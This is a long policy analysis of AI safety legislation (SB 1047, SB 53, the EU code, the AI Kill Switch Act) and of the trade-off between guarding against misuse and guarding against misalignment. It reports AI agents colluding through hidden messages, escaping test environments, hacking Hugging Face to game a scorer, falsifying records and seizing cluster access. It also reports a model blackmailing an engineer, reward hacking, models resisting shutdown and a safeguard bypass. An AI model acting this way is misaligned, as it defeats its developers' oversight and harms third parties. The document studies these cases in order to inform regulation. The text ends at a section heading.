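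The other three items mainly concern misuse. A model would count as hazardous if it could more than double what skilled teams of hackers achieve, cut the cost per vote of swinging an American election to about a fifth, or enable fewer than 20 moderately competent people to kill more than a million in a single incident. Greenblatt defined the hacking item by how much a model helps human attackers, but a misaligned model could use the same skill to break out of its developer's systems.

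All five items on Greenblatt's list measure what a model can do. They would not show whether a model that can copy itself is inclined to try. Hubinger had pointed to the same gap in 2023, warning that nobody yet knew how to test a model's choices well. Officials using a law built on such a list could tell when misalignment would become dangerous, but not whether a particular model was misaligned.

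Greenblatt supported the bill because he thought AI posed a substantial risk of catastrophe. He said his support also depended on believing at least one of three things: that serious misalignment might be reasonably likely, that powerful AI might favour attackers over defenders to a catastrophic degree, or that AI might cause explosive economic growth that brought dangers of its own. Someone who dismissed misalignment could therefore still back the bill because of the danger from attackers. Greenblatt liked the bill less after lawmakers removed the exemption for models that developers had shown to be harmless, because he thought the change raised costs without improving safety. He still expected the bill to do more good than harm.

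### The case for starting with misuse

Legislators can understand the danger of a terrorist with a pathogen without a theory of how machines acquire aims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for members, presented the dangers of misuse and misaligned AI very differently. Its section on biological weapons described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students explored how far chatbots could help an untrained person. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and given detailed advice about them. The exercise did not show that a novice could have made any of them, but the danger was easy to picture.

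The same analysis gave two examples of loss of control. In a boat-racing game, an AI system earned points by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race. In an experiment, an Anthropic model facing replacement showed an intent to blackmail the engineer responsible. The committee found these results troubling, but told members that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from rogue AI, partly because there was still little evidence.

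Misuse is also easier to test for before release. The results may be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial, but a company measuring how much a model helps novices need not ask whether the model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models made the danger of AI-assisted hacking more concrete. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes them as good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be valuable to defenders and dangerous in the wrong hands. From early April, Anthropic ran a programme for roughly fifty partner organisations. In June it released its newest version in two forms. Only a few organisations that defend networks or provide infrastructure could use Claude Mythos 5, which ran without some of the usual safeguards. The public received Claude Fable 5, the same model with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity,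 biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days after the public release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security and a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access worldwide on 1 July, after training a new filter to block that bypass.

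For advocates who put misuse first, the episode showed that, before anyone had died, a developer would restrict its best product and a government generally hostile to regulation would intervene. The Mythos models' abilities were real, but the episode is weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker would have done with them. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific finding.

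It also showed that user screening can exclude only people the company can identify. Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities, which it needed to comply with the order. Nationality is also a poor guide to who intends an attack. A law that relies on screening has to specify what companies must learn about their users, and privacy groups that would support weapons tests may object to those requirements.

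### The case for starting with misalignment

Advocates who put misalignment first worry about damage that a model could do before release. Vetting customers, for example, would not stop an engineer's coding agent from tampering with the company's computers.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, IBM researcher Osogami (2025) designs a regulatory scheme around this danger. He fears that agents capable of planning far ahead could cause human extinction, and that they might behave harmlessly in tests and pursue other aims later. He argues that compute thresholds will miss many of these agents because much of their reasoning ability comes from computation at run time, not from training. He would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators can treat sequences of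 100 as low-risk and allow them, so the limit rises as experience accumulates.

Under the scheme, regulators only need to count an agent's actions, not work out its goals. But it assumes that risk grows gradually with the length of a sequence, and that developers can recognise and exclude any action that would be harmful by itself. It would also restrict agents' ability to work unsupervised for hours, which is a large part of what makes them useful. Few companies would regard that as moderate regulation. A limit on each agent might also fail if many agents shared their work, as OpenAI's agents did the following summer.

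### What happened at OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave advocates of this view their first large example outside a staged experiment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. During training in May and June, agents running on new research models found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either ability in many of the training exercises. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the staff who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. Their repairs happened to clear the messages, and they resumed testing.

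In ExploitGym, the test that led to the breach, a model must break into a piece of software by using a particular flaw. Many of the tasks may be impossible. Before July, there were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their new message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up, and some turned to other companies' systems.

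The outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers but expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained them honestly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to agents searching for solutions, but agrees that many already had the answer. It adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

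OpenAI had told its models to hack and had lowered their safeguards, but its instructions confined each agent to one flaw in one program. In their written reasoning, the agents repeatedly described the attack as unauthorised or unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. A few declined, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had intended none of this, which makes it misalignment, even though the agents were only trying to get a passing score.

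Poor management also contributed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Better security would have helped, so a critic of misalignment rules could conclude that ordinary security law would have been enough. But a company that plans only for human intruders may not expect hundreds of its own test agents to pool their discoveries.

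OpenAI's most useful finding for lawmakers is about protections it had built for customers but not applied to this test. In later experiments, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but it was not running those monitors on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hindsight may have influenced that estimate, and the outside investigation did not cover it.

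If OpenAI is right, safeguards against misuse and misalignment overlap more than the usual argument suggests. Some of the filters that a company applies to its customers also work against a misaligned model in the laboratory, but only if the company turns them on there.

### What the investigation could not settle

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read that much, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had also powered roughly 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. They noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. They also could not run experiments on the research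 model that powered the other 95% of the agents.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Each of these questions matters more to a legislator than the number of messages. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks for access that would help answer the first two. Investigators could search the training data for similar incidents, or retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. A law requiring such access after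 a serious incident would target misalignment rather than misuse, because finding out why a criminal used a model does not require retraining it.

One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In 2024 Greenblatt was relatively calm about misuse because he expected small disasters to give warning of large ones. This small disaster gave warning of misalignment instead. Whether later disasters give warning depends partly on how visible they are. OpenAI's agents wrote their plans in plain language, and investigators would have much less evidence if a system concealed its reasoning.

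### From weapons to deceptive models

Lawmakers had begun to write about misaligned AI before the breach. SB 1047 mentioned harm by a model that acts with little supervision. In 2025, SB 53 went further by naming three ways a model might cause a catastrophe: giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the first is plainly about misuse. The law also requires developers' frameworks to address the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

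Only one type of reportable incident requires no actual harm, and it reflects the same concern. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

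Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI could dispute whether this clause covered the breach, and the investigators' findings support this view. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception for tests of deception probably would not have excused OpenAI. Agents falsified records of their own actions, which seems to be what the legislators had in mind, but the forgeries were minor and were meant to mislead a scorer. OpenAI could argue that no model had deceived its developer in a way that mattered, while a prosecutor could reply that the scorer was one of the developer's controls. Legislators could avoid this dispute by requiring a report whenever a model tampers with the records that people use to check it.

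European regulators gave loss of control the same status as weapons. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it calls for evaluation throughout a model's life. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber ability; and harmful manipulation. These correspond to four of the five items on Greenblatt's list. The fifth, faster AI research, is not one of the code's compulsory risks.

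The code also addresses the gap in Greenblatt's list. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies have to consider a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and add safeguards until the risk is below that level, which is close to what Campos demanded in 2023. But researchers have not invented a reliable test of propensities, and without one a company can't know whether it has met its own limit.

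American senators focused on misuse again when they negotiated a federal bill in September 2026, and the best-known proposals were tests for it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help to develop biological or nuclear weapons. An accident with misaligned AI had helped to revive the talks, however. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the pressure on Congress came partly from AI agents that had disobeyed instructions and hacked outside systems.

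Politicians may have chosen their examples simply because voters would recognise them. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the negotiations, spoke more broadly of making developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Stan noted that no text was public by mid-September. A duty to prevent "catastrophic risks" could cover misalignment if the bill defined the phrase widely enough. If the duty covered only weapons and cyberattacks by users, a company could comply without monitoring its own agents. The senators had not settled the matter by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

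### Whether the shared provisions are enough

Advocates who disagree about the main danger can still look for measures that reduce both. The following table compares seven common provisions.

| Provision | Effect on misuse | Effect on misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Keeps thieves from running the model without its safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
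| Biological testing | Shows whether the model needs filters before release | Slight: shows what harm a misaligned model could do |
| User screening | Keeps dangerous abilities from untrusted customers | None |
| Third-party audits | Check safeguards against malicious users | Check controls on the company's own models, if it has promised any |
| Reports on internal use | Slight: might reveal misuse by staff | Tell officials about risks that arise before release |
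| Reports of deceptive behaviour | Slight | Reveal models that evade their developer's monitoring |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report skipped weapons tests | Lets staff report weak control over internal models |

Weight security, audits and whistleblower protection help against both misuse and misaligned AI. Weight security does so most directly, but it has to be designed differently for each. A thief usually has to get in from outside, while a model may already be working on the company's network, so keeping outsiders out addresses only one of the two dangers. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

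Audits and whistleblower protection depend on what a company has promised. If a framework sets precise limits for biological risk but has only one vague paragraph about misalignment, an audit like Illinois's will be rigorous on biological risk and have almost nothing to check on misalignment. Whistleblower protection helps only if an employee understands that something is wrong and thinks managers are ignoring it. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the early messages and the people who handled the outage apparently did not share what they knew with each other, and a law against retaliation would not have changed that.

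A bill with only these three provisions would therefore be limited. It would not require biological tests or any monitoring of internal agents, and it might not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, where nobody had stolen a model and an annual audit could easily have come at the wrong time. For a worthwhile common programme, advocates who fear misuse would have to support rules on internal models, and those who fear misalignment would have to support weapons tests and user screening. SB 53 already combines weaker versions of several of these measures, so such an exchange is possible.

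The breach seems to have made it easier. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which work mainly on other issues. A demand that mainly concerns misaligned AI had gained support far beyond the people who worried about it in 2024.

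However, signing the letter required little compromise. All the signatories wanted more regulation, and none had to say which request to drop if senators would accept only one. Misuse tests would probably be easier to keep, because officials can explain them in a sentence and national laboratories already employ people who understand weapons. Advocates who fear misalignment would then have to decide whether to support a law that covered only misuse.

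Moderate regulation might be a reasonable compromise, but a law against misuse could give a misaligned model more time to work unseen. Suppose the law forbids a company to release a model until the model passes a test for biological risks, and the company needs six months to build adequate filters. During those months, malicious customers can't use the model, but the company's engineers can run thousands of copies to write software and do research, with no outside users to notice strange behaviour. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring the company to apply its monitoring and access controls to internal work from the start.

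Even a rule about internal deployment can apply too late. OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, the kind of test a company would run to satisfy SB 1047's check before internal use or the September letter's request. To cover that case, a law has to regulate the conditions under which companies train and test models, as well as the results. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests the model with tools. In August it asked California to require such monitoring, so at least one large developer was asking for a rule aimed at misaligned AI.

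## 2024 to 2026: whether the law should require a way to shut AI down

Monitoring helps only if the people who notice a dangerous model can stop it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, a requirement the bill's opponents called a "kill switch". Wiener left this requirement out of SB 53. According to Perez, a law professor who studies laws on stopping dangerous machines, neither Congress nor any state had imposed one on frontier developers by October 2026. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would do so and let the federal government order a shutdown.

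### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's final bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. The bill required developers to be able to do this before training began and to describe in detail, in their safety protocols, when they would do it, but it let them choose the method.

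The bill also required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown might pose to critical infrastructure. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to balance supply and demand, and the developer finds that some copies are ignoring instructions. Stopping every copy at once might cause a blackout, so the developer might stop most copies immediately and give the electricity company an hour to switch to an older system. The bill gave no guidance on how to weigh a likely blackout against a small chance of something much worse.

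The developer would have decided whether to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction but could not have ordered a shutdown directly. A separate clause would have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A cloud company could then have acted when a developer could not, although the bill would not have required it to.

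### The "kill switch" objection

Some developers could not have obeyed the first version of SB 1047's shutdown clause. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a developer loses control of an open model once somebody else downloads it, and that the bill did not explain how anyone could then shut it down. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* agreed that the original wording was incompatible with open models. Lawmakers narrowed the clause to copies in the developer's control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited this kind of amendment in arguing that the bill reflected the open-source community's concerns.

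Critics kept objecting after the wording changed. On 6 August, Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. She thought the requirement would "devastate the open-source community" and hurt universities, where students learn by studying open models. Representative Zoe Lofgren also raised the kill switch in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published.

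Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that a developer would have no duty to shut down a model no longer in its possession, for example after publishing the weights. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, gave Li the same answer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that copies run by other people were exempt.

The reply is correct and answers most of Li's objection. A student who had downloaded a model would have kept it whatever the developer did. Li's worry makes more sense for companies that use a model over the internet, because they lose access when the developer turns it off. But that risk would give them a reason to choose open models, which nobody can turn off remotely, so the clause might have helped the community that Li expected it to ruin.

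The drawback for safety advocates is that the exemption leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop. Better wording wouldn't fix this, because a developer can't switch off someone else's computer. A shutdown requirement therefore cannot replace checks before a developer publishes a model's weights.

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is often grouped with Li as a critic of the bill, but his complaint was different. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad*, he mentioned the shutdown requirement only in passing and mainly argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of general technology. An electric motor, for example, can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. He repeated the argument after the Assembly vote in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill*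 (2024), without discussing shutdown.

Ng's distinction suggests requiring an off switch on the product (the blender) and not on the underlying technology (the motor). That is adequate when the danger comes from a particular product. It would not have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the technology and had not turned the research model behind most of them into a product.

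### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act comes close to what Ng wanted. Its best-known stopping rule applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on how a system is used, which includes software for ranking job applicants. The supplier must give the people who oversee such a system a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An employer that has reason to think the software is dangerous must suspend its use. But Perez notes that no public authority can order anyone to press the button.

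For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is stronger than anything in SB 1047, but it concerns whether a model is available on the market, so it would do little about a research model that a company runs only for its own staff.

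### The June 2026 order

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By the next day, it had disabled both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

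An executive order signed about a week earlier did not authorise this. It set up voluntary reviews of new models and expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department instead relied on export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that this law fits, because a customer who asks a model questions does not receive the model. The customer might use the answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation. But export rules do not treat transferring software as transferring its source code merely because a skilled engineer could, with much effort, reconstruct the code. According to the essay, there is little reason to treat distillation differently.

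In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, including tests for loss of control (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

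Some supporters of AI oversight also disliked the order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author had backed every serious attempt at reviewable oversight, called export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had. The think tank CEPA complained that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks had taken useful tools from the people who defend against them.

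The episode shows that a developer can cut off its customers quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a company could stop a misaligned model. The order restricted who could use the models but let Anthropic's American employees continue, so a misaligned model could have kept running inside the company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would amend the Homeland Security Act. The account below follows the copy of the bill published by Lieu's office.

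The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, which would ease the concern critics had about SB 1047's fixed cost threshold.

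A company that meets these tests would need to be able to stop the system from answering requests, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. SB 1047 also required the ability to stop training. The new bill does not mention training, so a court would have to decide whether shutting down a "technology" includes stopping its training.

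If a company's released model hides some of its actions from the company's monitoring software, the company must report this to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, Homeland Security can order a response proportionate to the incident, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users. Officials then check that the company has complied and report to Congress.

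The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and Homeland Security has five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so a company that has done nothing wrong might be offline for a week before it receives a first answer. The bill sets no conditions for ending a shutdown, whereas Anthropic at least got its models back after training a new filter.

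Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. These fines are much larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earns more than that from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. Defying the order would not necessarily be more profitable, because a shutdown would also save running costs and the government could ask a court to enforce the order, but the fine alone might not persuade the largest companies to comply.

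Under the bill's published text, the government could use this power only after Homeland Security determines that a listed incident "has occurred". A model that merely could help someone make a weapon would not qualify. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power more broadly, as covering models that the government considers too dangerous.

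The list of incidents, however, is broad. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, but also interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and any "loss-of-control scenario", which covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, however little harm results. Read literally, that would include a coding agent that is asked to fix a program and instead edits the tests so that the program appears to work. Companies might have to send Homeland Security thousands of trivial reports. An official who wanted to act against a company could probably find a qualifying incident, although the order would still have to be proportionate.

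### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the breach and to the problems behind the Fable order. But the bill fits the breach badly. Its published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the drafters are very unlikely to have designed it around the details.

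It is unclear whether the bill would cover the model involved. Nearly all of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, although Lieu's office blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI earned nothing from the research model and did not offer it to anyone, so the model is exempt if a company must meet the bill's tests separately for each model. But that reading would also exempt every new model until the calendar year after it had earned $500 million, which would defeat the purpose of the bill. A judge might instead rule that OpenAI qualifies because of its other products and that its duties then extend to any model expensive enough to count.

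The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability. The government could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of the environment in this test. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition and that the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. The drafters probably wanted to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely without reporting it. They could do that and still cover an escape by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

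Even if a court decided both points against OpenAI, a shutdown duty would not have stopped the attack any earlier. OpenAI could presumably have turned the agents off, but it did not know what they were doing. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Homeland Security could not have ordered the agents shut down before then because nobody had identified them.

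The reporting rule might have done more good than the shutdown requirement. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, during training, which the bill does not exclude as clearly as testing. If those messages counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report them to Homeland Security by about mid-June, several weeks before the attack. The report could have helped only if the bill covered the research model, the team understood what it had seen, and officials acted on early and puzzling evidence. The rule would still improve on SB 53, which might not have required a report even about the attack.

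But in a fast-moving emergency, a shutdown order may no longer help if the government learns of the loss of control 15 days late.

### What stops harmful AI in practice

Perez tried to find out how often anyone stops an AI system while it is doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He developed his method on 80 incidents and applied it to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified these independently under written rules, and Perez resolved disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

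Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own products 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times, courts ordered one 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off built into the system, the nearest thing in the data to a kill switch.

Perez also asked what would have made a stop possible. In 340 of the 972 incidents without one, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but 506 lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, is a typical example of the legal gap. Researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution existed to review and withdraw it.

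These totals suggest that legislators should worry more about legal authority than about shutdown technology. The pattern reverses for the systems that safety advocates fear most, agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Among these, technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in only 5. The 30 cases seem to support a duty to build in a means of shutdown, but 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, which is too few to guide a law about frontier models.

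The 80% figure also needs care because the database records things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was over. A fatal 2016 crash, in which Tesla's driver-assistance software failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky, counts as an incident with no stop, though no regulator could have intervened in the seconds available. About half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and many concern deepfakes or misinformation, which have little to do with loss of control.

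Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The two models' initial answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements, and also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had given the same answer, changing 5. The rules counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by convention, which partly explains why legal gaps are so common in the results. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that software cannot reliably detect such content would move many of those cases to the technical column.

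Perez then read forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contained a binding duty or power to stop something, and only the EU's AI Act and one law each in South Korea and Vietnam provided for stopping a system in operation. The forty include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately and where few people would expect to find emergency shutdowns. Excluding them raises the share from about a sixth to about a quarter, or seven out of 27. But none of the seven explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may restart.

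South Korea's law shows why a legal power to shut AI down may achieve little on its own. Any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but no particular office is responsible for noticing the danger or deciding what to do. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency.

### Whether advocates should rely on a switch

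Several safety groups supported the AI Kill Switch Act, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, and even ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's American director, Connor Leahy, wrote in a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that the bill was a great step in the right direction but that "more work is needed" on the risk of extinction. Leahy has argued that policies that do not target superintelligence will fail to address its risks, so he may have supported the bill because he thought it would not compete with a ban, or would help to enforce one.

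The best argument for the duty is that almost any response to loss of control, such as a model breaking into computers, requires somebody to turn the model off. The duty should also be easy to meet for models that a company runs on its own servers, since Anthropic disabled two such models within about a day. Compliance would be harder if a company had to find and stop thousands of agents working on many clusters, but the duty would also be most useful then, because the company might not otherwise discover that it can't stop them until it needs to.

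The switch would probably not work against every system. Researchers have long argued that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, and some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited such tests as a reason to pass the bill, but they are equally a reason to doubt that it would be enough. The switch would not stop a model that could hide its plans until it had copied itself elsewhere. Perez classed only two of 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. One involved a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. The small number is reassuring about past systems but is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

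The bills also leave a gap for copies running on other people's computers. The House bill would not impose a shutdown duty on a company that only rents out servers. SB 1047 would have, but only if a customer was using enough computing power to train a frontier model, and running a stolen copy takes far less. Perez recommends a duty to maintain a way to stop a system at every point where someone could halt it, and an emergency power over cloud providers and other infrastructure. He also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence that would justify a stop, and essential services to have backups that do not depend on AI.

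People may also fail to use a switch that works. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. An AI company would have stronger reasons to hesitate, because shutting down its main product would cost it a great deal of money and the evidence might be a few strange log entries that engineers could explain away.

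A law that requires a switch may make this worse if legislators and the public then assume that someone will press it in time. This concern is a form of the substitution argument, and the name "kill switch" makes the assumption easier by implying that one action ends the danger. Advocates can reduce the risk by explaining what the bill would leave undone, as Leahy briefly did. They could also ask for monitoring in the same bill, since better monitoring would have helped OpenAI more than a better switch in the Hugging Face case.

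The power to order a shutdown deserves more suspicion than the duty to be able to carry one out. After the June order, it is reasonable to worry that officials might shut down a model on undisclosed evidence. The House bill would improve on that order by requiring a finding, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to an appeals court. But it would not repeal the export-control power, so an administration could still try to use that power to avoid the new procedure.

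Congress could separate the two parts of the bill and require the capability without giving any official the power to order its use, as SB 1047 did. Advocates who distrust the government would lose little by supporting that version. Those who distrust the companies would want officials to have the power too, because a developer racing its competitors may be the last to admit that its model has to be shut down. A reasonable middle position is to give officials the power but have the order lapse unless they explain the evidence to a judge within a few days.

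MIRI, Soares's organisation, uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development in every major country. Its researchers want governments to build this switch, and they favour eventually using it. Governments would need to know where the most advanced chips are and be able to check what people do with them. Turning off one company's model does not stop its rivals. MIRI also intends the switch to work before anyone builds a superintelligent system, because by the time such a system misbehaves it may be too late to turn off anything.

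The House bill would contribute very little to an international halt. It would give Homeland Security some experience of investigating AI companies and checking that they had obeyed an order, which a halt would also require, but it would not help officials find a secret data centre or persuade another country to close one. An advocate who shares MIRI's view of the danger can still support the bill, as Leahy did, since a company that cannot stop its own model could not obey a treaty.

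## 2025 to 2026: federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state law

By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws, and Congress had passed none. Several members of Congress proposed national safety rules in exchange for limits on the states' power to write their own. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several. Safety advocates would get rules backed by the federal government's staff and money, but the trade would weaken the state legislatures, which had passed every American frontier safety law so far.

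How much the states lose depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours. New York's shorter deadline would stand if the federal rule were a floor, but a ceiling would replace it with the 15-day deadline. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a ceiling with a 15-day deadline.

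### Why advocates distrusted the offer

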